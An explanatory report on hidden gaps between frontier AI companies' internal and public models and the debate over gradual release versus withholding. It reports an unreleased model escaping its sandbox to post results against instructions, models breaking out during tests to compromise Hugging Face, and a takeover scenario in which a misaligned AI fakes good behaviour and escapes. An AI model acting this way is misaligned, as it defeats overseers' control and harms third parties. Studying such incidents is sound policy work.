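# When a powerful AI system is revealed without public precursors

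## How an AI system can appear without warning

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and each model exists for weeks or months before the public can use it. During that time, the company decides what outsiders learn. It may announce the model early, show it to a few partners, or say nothing until launch. If it says nothing and the model is far more capable than anything outsiders have seen, the public learns about the advance without warning.

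By late 2026, unreleased models had become an ordinary news subject. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they had released. Outsiders had seen some of the output, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented using a "research" version of Claude, but they could not use the models themselves.

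### From training run to public release

To build a frontier model, a company first pretrains a neural network on a very large body of text, adjusting the network until it predicts that text well. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor, since predicting text and compressing it are equivalent problems. The pretraining loss, often given as perplexity, measures how well the model predicts text, and lower is better. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for passing tests. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

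Outsiders see almost nothing of this. Some estimate a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, but their estimates have not been good. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that people often overestimate training compute, and that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations each, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from work after pretraining, including letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. So a company can make a model much stronger without another giant training run that outsiders might notice.

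The company's staff then test what the model can do and look for dangerous abilities. Outside evaluators sometimes get early access too, such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. The public usually learns the results at launch from the system card, which describes the tests and is published with the model.

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model for real work, before or without releasing it. It often overlaps with testing. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that during prerelease testing the models helped the company's engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations. Using a model internally can give a company a large advantage. In *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, called the Astra model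 "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said the productivity gain had moved some of OpenAI's plans forward by six months.

Researchers do not agree on how to define internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects several definitions, most of which require that only the company has access to the model, and notes that some internal models are later released while others never are. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) objects to the exclusivity requirement because companies also use publicly available models for privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining their own infrastructure. It prefers the term "unreleased models" for those that only the company can access. A company that uses a public model internally hides how it uses the model, but a company with an unreleased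 model also hides what the model can do, and hiding capabilities is what leads to sudden disclosure.

Internal deployment is the stage of a model's life cycle that outsiders can see least. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as upstream of release, because a company's decisions at this stage determine which products exist later and when. Regulators cannot find out independently which internal systems exist. They need this information to oversee companies, but only existing oversight could compel companies to provide it.

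In a limited release, the company gives the model to chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders then know that the system exists, but they know little about it beyond what the company and its partners choose to tell them. A company can also run limited and public releases at the same time. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

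Public release makes a model available to anyone who signs up, pays or downloads it. The public can check the company's claims only after this point. Even then, the released model may not be the company's best, since a company can keep a strong model private and sell a cheaper one trained to imitate it (a technique called distillation).

### A jump in capability and a jump in knowledge

When people say that an AI system "came out of nowhere", they may mean a capability jump or a disclosure jump. In a capability jump, the best model in existence is suddenly much better than the best model from a short time before. In a disclosure jump, outsiders learn a lot at once, whether progress inside the company was sudden or gradual.

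When a company improves a system steadily in private, its eventual disclosure looks like a sudden jump in capability, even though no such jump occurred. Suppose a company improves its system by 5% a week for a year and publishes nothing until the last day. Its staff see 52 small improvements, while everyone else sees a single improvement by a factor of about 12.6.

A disclosure jump happens when a company stops publishing for a while, or when it reveals its newest system instead of the next one in line. Delay alone does not cause one. If a company published every model exactly nine months late, outsiders would see the same improvements as the staff, in increments of the same size, nine months later.

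It is hard to tell the two kinds of jump apart using only public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone who looked only at the public models in Anthropic's own capability scores could argue for a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That reading no longer fits when the internal models are included. The scores then suggest a general acceleration, and the estimate of the new pace rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier one.

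OpenAI's loss data also reached the public late. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published figures for models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Their fit puts the break in February, about nine months before outsiders got the data. This is a mild case, because the public had already used many of the models and had some sense of how good they were. The scores also come from a fixed set of text taken from OpenAI's own codebase, so the sevenfold acceleration may not apply to general ability.

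A duty to inform others cannot give advance notice of a real capability jump, because the jump surprises the company too. The company could have avoided a disclosure jump, since someone inside had the information all along.

### What outsiders usually see first

A public precursor is an earlier sign that outsiders could have seen, such as a weaker released model, a paper or a benchmark score. Precursors have become very frequent. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts the flagship text and reasoning models of seven major developers and finds 8 releases in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. With a new flagship about every week, anyone can draw a trend line and guess where it goes next.

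Much of the public evidence of AI progress depends on companies having something to sell. A company taking a "straight shot", which means building a superintelligent system without releasing products along the way, would leave much less evidence. Safe Superintelligence set out to do this in 2024.

| Public precursor | What outsiders can learn from it | Does a company without products produce it? |
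|---|---|---|
| Weaker released models | A direct baseline for the next model | Never |
| Benchmark runs by independent users | A trend, free of the company's own choice of tests | Never |
| User reports of faults and misuse | How the system fails in ordinary hands | Never |
| Prices and revenue from the model | How useful buyers find it | Never |
| System cards | Test results and known risks | Only by choice, since there is no launch to prompt one |
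| Papers, contest results, published proofs | That a certain ability exists | Only by choice |
| Leaks and remarks by staff | Rumours of varying quality | Sometimes |
| Fundraising, hiring, data centres | The scale of the effort | Usually, though these reveal little about capability |

The precursors marked "never" are also the ones a company controls least. Once a model is on sale, outsiders run their own tests and publish the scores, good or bad. If a company has no products, outsiders see only what it chooses to publish or accidentally reveals. They can still look at its competitors and assume that it is doing about as well, which is a reasonable guess until the company finds a method that the others lack.

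Results from an unreleased model are an unusual kind of precursor. In August 2025, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* described an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and that the public would not get for months. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. Mills also attributes that year's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models. Such events show that a strong system exists, but they are a poor measure of its abilities because outsiders see one impressive output and cannot try the system on anything else.

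### How large the gap is

The internal–public gap is the difference, in months or in capability, between a company's best internal model and the best model the public can use. No one publishes regular measurements of it, so the available evidence is a guess by an informed observer, calculations from old release dates, records of testing periods and, since late 2026, a few data points from the companies.

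In the AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announce a frontier capability roughly three to nine months after it first exists. Release may come later still. Kokotajlo expected the delay before announcement to grow once a company had AGI, which the essay defines as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo thought the company's leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and the government shutting them down. They would also need fewer people in on the secret, since the system could do much of the research. But Kokotajlo acknowledged that hiding such a system would be difficult if training it required, say, constant learning from millions of customers.

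In early 2025, some people disputed that companies were already holding models back for longer, and argued that the delays might even be shrinking. Release dates gave this view some support. GPT-4 finished pretraining in August 2022 and was released to the public seven months later, in March 2023. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released one version in June 2024 and another in October, so the delay was two to five months for the first or six to nine for the second. These figures are too imprecise to show whether delays were getting longer.

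Testing periods provide a floor, because a model must exist before anyone can test it. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published ones, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results:

- OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch.
- METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, the longest documented window among recent models.
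- For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested for eight days.
- For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the same institute had three working days. Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave no formal assessment because the experiments would have taken too long.

Shorter testing windows do not show that the gap shrank, because a company may use a model internally for months and bring in outside testers in the last week. Many models have no published testing period, so the list may not represent the industry.

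The newest figures come from the companies themselves. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, remarking that labs rarely share this kind of data. 机器之心 reported that the charts end with three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026, none of which the public could use. The August model was therefore between three and four months old and still unreleased, which is consistent with Kokotajlo's range but doesn't narrow it. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, which was less than four weeks old. This shows a gap in capability, but its length in months will be known only when a public model reaches the same level. If Anthropic never releases the August model, that model's delay will have no end date.

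Outside checks have been slow and partial. METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with access to a private version, and concluded that the models of 15 July might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July. It had unusually deep access for the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to AP (2026), the study's main finding was that Anthropic now develops its systems about twice as fast as a year before.

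Epoch AI, a research group, reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This better-known gap is between models that are already public, so the gap between internal and public models adds to it.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, gives two reasons to expect the gap between internal and public models to widen. First, a public launch requires work that takes effort away from building the next model: building classifiers that catch misuse, designing interfaces, securing the model at cloud partners, dealing with lawyers, and training the model in skills such as making slides, which the company's own researchers hardly need. Second, when progress speeds up, the same delay produces a larger gap in capability, as the sceptics of early 2025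 had already conceded.

### An illustrative calculation

If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, it grows unseen by a factor of 2^(*g*/*d*) during a gap of *g* months. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any particular company. They assume that the measure doubles every four months at the ordinary pace and that any faster pace lasts for the whole gap.

| Gap | Ordinary pace | Twice as fast | Three times as fast |
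|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 23 | 108 |

The factor of 108 arises because nine months at triple pace contain 27 months of ordinary progress, or 6.75 doublings. Suppose the public model can handle tasks that take a skilled person two hours. With a two-month gap at the ordinary pace, the internal model can handle tasks of just under three hours, and few people would notice the difference. With a nine-month gap at the same pace, it can handle tasks of nine and a half hours, a long working day. With a nine-month gap at triple pace, it can handle tasks of about 215 hours, more than five working weeks.

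The four-month doubling has some empirical support. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems can complete, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. Across that interval, nine months at the ordinary pace would multiply task length by about 3.3 to 6.2. The tripled pace is more speculative. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimates Anthropic's pace at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.3 to 3, so three is the top of the range, and METR derived the estimate from a different capability index. Task length is also an unreliable measure for long tasks. Reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate. A system that can complete tasks 108 times as long is not necessarily 108 times as useful or dangerous.

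### Whether companies would keep their best models inside

All of this assumes that a company wants to hold a model back. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. One topic was whether the interviewees expected companies to publicly deploy models that could meaningfully speed up AI research.

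Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public deployment, and six expected a mixture or thought it would depend on the company or on government. The abstract gives a higher count, 17 of all 25 participants, for the broader expectation that companies or governments would increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves.

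The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 transcripts, was competitive advantage, because selling a tool that speeds up AI research means selling it to rivals. In ten transcripts, participants mentioned scarce computing power. One reckoned that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries, which would make renting the machines to customers a poor use of them. Participants in ten transcripts also mentioned money as a reason to doubt secrecy. A startup founder thought that people overrate the chances of it because the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and investors want to see revenue. Some participants expected the government to step in, and a few doubted that any company could keep such a secret for long, given espionage and staff who change jobs.

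The proportions do not deserve much weight. The sample was not random, ten of the 25 participants came through personal connections and referrals, and fewer than one in seven of those invited took part. One author developed the interview codes alone, Anthropic's model Claude helped to sort the transcripts into categories, and nobody measured how closely a second coder would have agreed. The participants were also making predictions about systems that did not exist at the time. By "internal" they generally meant withheld from the public, so a government agency might still know about such a system. The participants' reasons are more useful than the counts because they identify what would influence a company's decision.

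Events since then seem to fit the mixed answer best. Mills's sources describe a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026 over whether to stop releasing future frontier models publicly. That month, Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale while it had a stronger model in-house.

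## The case for gradual public release

Iterative deployment means releasing a series of gradually stronger models, so that society can adapt to each one and people can find its faults before a stronger one arrives. OpenAI, the policy's best-known advocate, traces the idea to its handling of GPT-2, a text-generating model from 2019.

### From GPT-2 to a general policy

OpenAI at first published only a smaller version of GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company feared that people would use large language models to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It published the full model later, as part of a gradual release.

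OpenAI set out its general policy in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and planned to release successively more powerful systems on the way. It wrote that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". It said it would significantly change its plans if releases came to do more harm than good by empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, or accelerating an unsafe race.

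Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave the reasoning behind the policy. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. The only way to practise for such a moment is to treat today's weak systems as if they were dangerous, and OpenAI now said this was why it had been cautious with GPT-2. It had since come to see the first AGI as one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems, and to believe that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

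Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this history. The Decoder reports his view that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI's new document did not mention staged deployment, in which a company releases a model in stages and evaluates it along the way. If OpenAI overreacted with GPT-2, companies should release sooner, but if the staged release worked as intended, they should start small and widen access as evidence comes in. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warned against concluding that OpenAI had been foolish without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but nobody could have been sure of that in advance.

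In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". He also wrote that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that companies and governments would sometimes need to solve serious problems together before going further.

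OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, adds a much stronger condition. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The statement leaves open where the first limit should be and who would check. Still, it goes much further than OpenAI did in 2023, when the company mentioned holding back only as something it might do one day.

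### What gradual release should achieve

Testers can only try what they think of, and test conditions never quite match real use. OpenAI learned this in mid-2026 after giving some staff access to an unreleased model that works on its own for long periods, the same one that disproved a famous conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In one experiment described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack. It got out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and also posted them to a public code repository. Existing tests had not caught this sort of behaviour. OpenAI paused access, turned such incidents into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access.

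OpenAI wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. But the users were OpenAI's own staff, so the episode mainly supports widening access in stages. A million strangers would probably have found more faults, since they would have tried more and odder things than employees do, but we can't tell from this episode how many more. They would also have been exposed to the faults they found.

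One argument for gradual release is that people, policymakers and institutions need to see and use an AI system before they can adapt the economy or write sensible rules. In 2023 OpenAI observed that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes it very hard to plan without real systems to learn from. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* similarly says that preparing for superintelligence, both technically and politically, is easier with concrete AI systems to think about.

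However, splitting AI progress into smaller releases does not slow it down. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law gets no extra time if twenty small releases replace two large ones over the same two years. OpenAI seems to accept this. In 2023 it wrote that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and they want an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when necessary. Gradual release will give institutions more time only if there is some such way to slow development.

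Gradual release should also let the public form a view. OpenAI wanted people to work out collectively what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". It also argues that if many people can use the best systems, a few companies can't keep the advantages for themselves. Even Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence set out to build superintelligence without releasing earlier products, has moved some way towards showing AI to the public gradually.

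But people can get used to almost anything, and a series of small changes may never alarm them. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recalled that when AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, daily life "just kept going", even though people had talked about this milestone for decades. OpenAI added that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, although much stronger systems existed. By then the public had been using ChatGPT for almost three years. People may have been calm because they had adapted well. But if they had so little idea of what the systems could do, it is hard to believe that using them had prepared people for what came next.

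Finally, gradual release should keep errors small enough to correct. OpenAI wanted to minimise situations in which the world has only "one shot to get it right". This works if each model resembles the one before it, and OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive". If a new method produces a jump in capability, a company that has released every previous model will still be unprepared for the next one.

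Correcting an error also requires a way to undo it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall files that people have downloaded. Even a single output can be hard to take back. OpenAI quickly closed the public post that its long-running model had made, but other people had already seen the method in it, and several later record-setting entries to the same benchmark cite the post.

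### Small steps with a large gap

OpenAI's argument concerns the size of each step between public models, much more than how far those models trail the company's best internal one. A company can keep the steps small while the gap is large. If the company in the earlier illustration of a nine-month gap releases a new model every month at the ordinary pace, each public model is only about 1.2 times as capable as the previous one, although the internal model is 4.8 times as capable as the public one. At triple pace, the monthly step eventually grows to 1.7 times and the gap to 108 times. Users would notice that upgrades had become more impressive but would have no way of guessing the size of the gap.

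A lab can therefore release models regularly and still have a large hidden lead. In June 2026 OpenAI was introducing GPT-5.6 to its first outside users, while the model that had disproved Erdős's conjecture remained internal. When OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, it wrote that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside frontier labs and driving research there. Product releases alone won't give the public that understanding.

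### Why delaying release could make matters worse

The AI Futures Project has a stronger argument for public release, and it is mainly about this gap. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* appeared around the end of June 2026, in rougher form than the group's usual work because the subject was urgent. Its author recommends that companies and governments not delay public release unless they also slow down AI development and internal deployment. The concern is an AI takeover, either by a system with goals that no human shares or by one acting for a single person or small group. The argument runs as follows:

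1. A company uses an AI internally for AI research, and this AI helps to build a more capable successor. The company releases the successor. If the successor can't or won't take over, the company puts it to work on research in turn, and the cycle repeats.
2. The goals of the AI that could eventually take over depend on the goals of the AI that did the research. Once a misaligned AI has fully automated that research, it is probably too late to intervene by controlling the release of a later model.
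3. People are unlikely to keep a takeover-capable AI from the public for long. It may fake good behaviour during testing, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release. It will be extremely useful, so competition will push towards releasing it. It may also escape, or someone may steal it.
4. In the meantime, public release has large benefits. Society can see what AI can do and react, more people hold some of the power, and outsiders can use strong models for safety research and for coordinating with each other.

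The author illustrates the timing with *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of AI development. In late 2027, a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity only in 2030, years after anyone could have stopped it. The public models are months behind, and only the leading company and a few senior officials see the intelligence explosion, which is partly why nobody acts effectively.

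If internal research has already settled a later model's goals, a safety check just before public release comes too late. Whether the check also does harm depends on how much good the release would have done in the meantime, and in particular on whether outsiders can act on what they learn. They can learn what AI can do from a public model, but not how the company is using its models for research. If no one outside the company has the power to slow it down, a smaller gap makes the public's fears more accurate but does little else. The author also expects public release to increase awareness, without considering that familiarity might dull it.

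An incident soon supported part of the argument. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environments during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face (OpenAI, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). Delaying a public release could not have prevented this harm, because it came from testing inside the company. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models improve. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. These steps were roughly what the AI Futures author had asked for, since they slowed development and not only release. But the incident doesn't show whether a misaligned AI would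 pass its goals on to its successors, which the argument depends on heavily.

The author concedes that a company could in theory safely hold a powerful AI system back, because an AI would need more capability to take over from inside a company than after public release. Internal use might also help a company find out whether a model is aligned, although the author would rather start in a setting with lower stakes than AI research.

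A more radical recommendation, made in a footnote, is that companies publicly release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research *before* using them for their own AI research. This would close the gap where the author thinks it matters most. A company would also lose the kind of head start that OpenAI had with Astra. It's hard to imagine a company releasing a model this way voluntarily unless its rivals had to do the same.

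### Attackers and defenders

Public release gives a model to attackers as well as everyone else. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of AI's risks to humanity, told Fortune that gradual rollouts may expose the real world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them. The objection has become more serious since then. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Given suitable tools, a model at this level can find unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended targets without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI later released the model with stronger protections, and the company's *Safety overview* describes GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

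OpenAI's main reply is that dangerous abilities will spread anyway. In its cybersecurity action plan, the company predicts that a small number of leading American labs won't keep frontier cyber capability to themselves for long. It describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available. This is a good reason to hurry, but also a reason to give defenders access first, through a limited release followed by a public one. The wait between the two should depend on how quickly others catch up, because holding back the original model no longer protects anyone from attackers who can download an equally good one.

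The AI Futures author concedes that delaying public release would probably reduce near-term risk from the first models that pose a non-negligible risk of catastrophic misuse, but considers the catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models quite low. Over the next one to five years or so, the effect of delay is less clear, because public use helps people understand the risks and lets a wider range of defenders prepare. In the long term, the author thinks delay is likely to be harmful. If the worst misuse eventually involves technologies that superintelligent systems invent, today's specific defences will matter less than how well society has handled the arrival of AI in general.

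Biological weapons probably favour the attacker more than cyberattacks do, but a company can train a model to refuse dangerous biology requests without hampering defenders much. Refusing cybersecurity requests hampers defenders more, because they need many of the same abilities as attackers.

AI Futures Notes also describes an opposite strategy, in which companies deliberately keep public models well below the frontier to give defenders as large an advantage as possible. This might work better against misuse, but it would be expensive and take discipline. If that discipline failed and a much stronger model suddenly became public, society would face a bigger jump than if companies had released models gradually.

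### Rivals who learn from the outputs

The author calls faster AI research by competitors "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. Competitors can use a released model to automate their own research, or train their models on its outputs. Both bring dangerous capabilities closer and shrink the leading developer's advantage. The author guesses that the benefits outweigh this downside, but does not try to measure either.

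A smaller lead can be both a benefit and a loss. The author welcomes broad access because it stops one company from becoming too powerful, partly by reducing its lead. Whether that reduction is also a loss depends on what the company would have done with the extra time. Six months of work on making its system safer would be valuable, but if the company would have spent them racing ahead, everyone else may be better off without that lead.

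Withholding a model does not completely stop others from learning from it either, because a single public output can be enough. The post by OpenAI's long-running model contained a better way to train a small language model. While that model was still internal, another company tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the same task, and Opus found the post, used the method in its own entry and credited the source.

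Companies could release a model but block its use for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. That would give competitors less help, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to test the public model on AI research, which is the ability they most need to know about if the AI Futures argument is right.

### Laws that may widen the gap

The author lists several decisions, laws and proposals that have delayed public release or might do so:

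- Anthropic's voluntary decision to hold back Claude Mythos, which it had been using internally since 24 February 2026;
- the US government's export controls on Claude Fable and its restrictions on GPT-5.6;
- the EU AI Act, which sets requirements that large models must meet before companies can offer them in the EU;
- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish a report before releasing a frontier model;
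- proposals to make developers liable for substantial harm.

The author worries that a rule can make release slower or more expensive while leaving internal use alone. The items on the list vary widely in how well they fit this description. The export controls on Fable, for example, may have delayed internal deployment too. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 affected only its release. OpenAI wrote that it believed in broad access but was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government pushed for this in June and had lifted the restrictions by 8 July, so they lasted at most about five weeks. By then, Mythos had been in internal use for more than four months without a public release, and Anthropic had at first held it back by choice. The author doesn't estimate how much the EU and state laws delay release, if at all.

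The case against liability is now much weaker. The concern was that liability would discourage release without affecting internal deployment, which causes no direct harm. Within weeks, OpenAI's internal tests had harmed another company. A liability rule covering such incidents would give developers a reason to be careful long before release.

The author is "far from confident" that these policies do more harm than good, and concedes that delaying release may be a useful first step towards delaying internal deployment or development. The author thinks people who support delays for that reason should admit it, at least to themselves. Under OpenAI's framework, Astra's Critical rating already required stronger protections both during development and before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also sets out separate measures for research, internal deployment and external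 deployment.

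## The case for withholding a system until it is ready

Some developers and officials would rather keep a powerful AI system from the public until they consider it ready. A company can keep the system entirely secret, or show it only to a government or a few chosen defenders. People who favour complete secrecy mostly want to shield the developer from outside pressure, while those who favour selective access want to prevent the system from harming others.

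### The straight shot

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple. In its founding statement, SSI called itself a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". GZERO Media's *What is safe superintelligence* reports that Sutskever told Bloomberg the company would do nothing else until it had built one. By "safe" he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety.

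SSI argued that its staff would have fewer distractions without product cycles, and that its business model would shield its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. It planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, which it called scaling "in peace".

Events at OpenAI show why withholding a system until it is ready might appeal to a safety researcher. *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superintelligence safety team with Sutskever, resigned and accused the company of breaking a promise to give the team 20% of its computing power. A company with paying customers needs its chips to serve them now, and it can nearly always postpone safety research for another week.

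Serving customers also costs money that could go to research. In Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said that SSI had raised $3 billion, and that rivals had raised far more but spent much of it on running models for users, on engineers and salespeople, and on product features. Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that bigger companies split their computing power among many projects, and that showing that a different idea works doesn't require the largest possible scale. So the plan depends on SSI having a better idea. If SSI is building the same kind of system as everyone else, the companies with revenue will probably build it first.

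Withholding a system also protects the idea behind it. Sutskever declined to describe his thoughts on how AI could learn as efficiently as people do, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He expected rivals to learn from a company's release that "something different is possible, and that is information", even though they wouldn't know how the new system worked. A small company has good reason to hide even that from rivals who could use ten times as many chips to work on the problem.

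Probably the best argument for withholding a system is that a company can still release it later, but often can't undo a release. If the staff are unsure whether a system is safe, waiting a month unnecessarily looks less harmful than releasing a dangerous system. However, this assumes that the system does no harm before release, and OpenAI's unreleased models attacked Hugging Face from inside a test. It also assumes that the staff use the extra month to find out whether the system is safe, and that no rival releases something equally dangerous in the meantime.

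### What SSI has shown, and to whom

SSI guards its work closely. In early 2025 it had about 20 employees and a website with little more than a 223-word mission statement. Israel Hayom's *A secret AI startup in Tel Aviv got $30B* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company discouraged staff from mentioning it on their LinkedIn profiles. Job candidates had to put their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks signals, before entering the office.

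Investors kept paying anyway. The funding dates below follow FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026).

| Date | Event | What the public learned about the technology |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Sutskever, Gross and Levy found SSI | The goal, and that no products would come before it |
| September 2024 | SSI raises $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation | That research would take "a couple of years" before any launch |
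| April 2025 | SSI raises $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation | Nothing |
| November 2025 | Sutskever gives a long interview | That the work concerns how models generalise from what they have learned |
| July 2026 | Nvidia invests a reported $5 billion | That Nvidia had seen the research and liked it |
| August 2026 | An investor says that a first model is due that month | Rumours |

Nvidia (2026), the leading maker of AI chips, announced its partnership with SSI on 27 July. Nvidia had entered the deal "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research", and its newest hardware would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. The announcement mentions no regulator with similar access. Outsiders who wanted to judge the research had to rely on the opinion of Nvidia, which is hardly neutral because it sells the chips SSI will use. The Israeli technology site CTech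 observed that SSI had largely asked investors to trust Sutskever himself.

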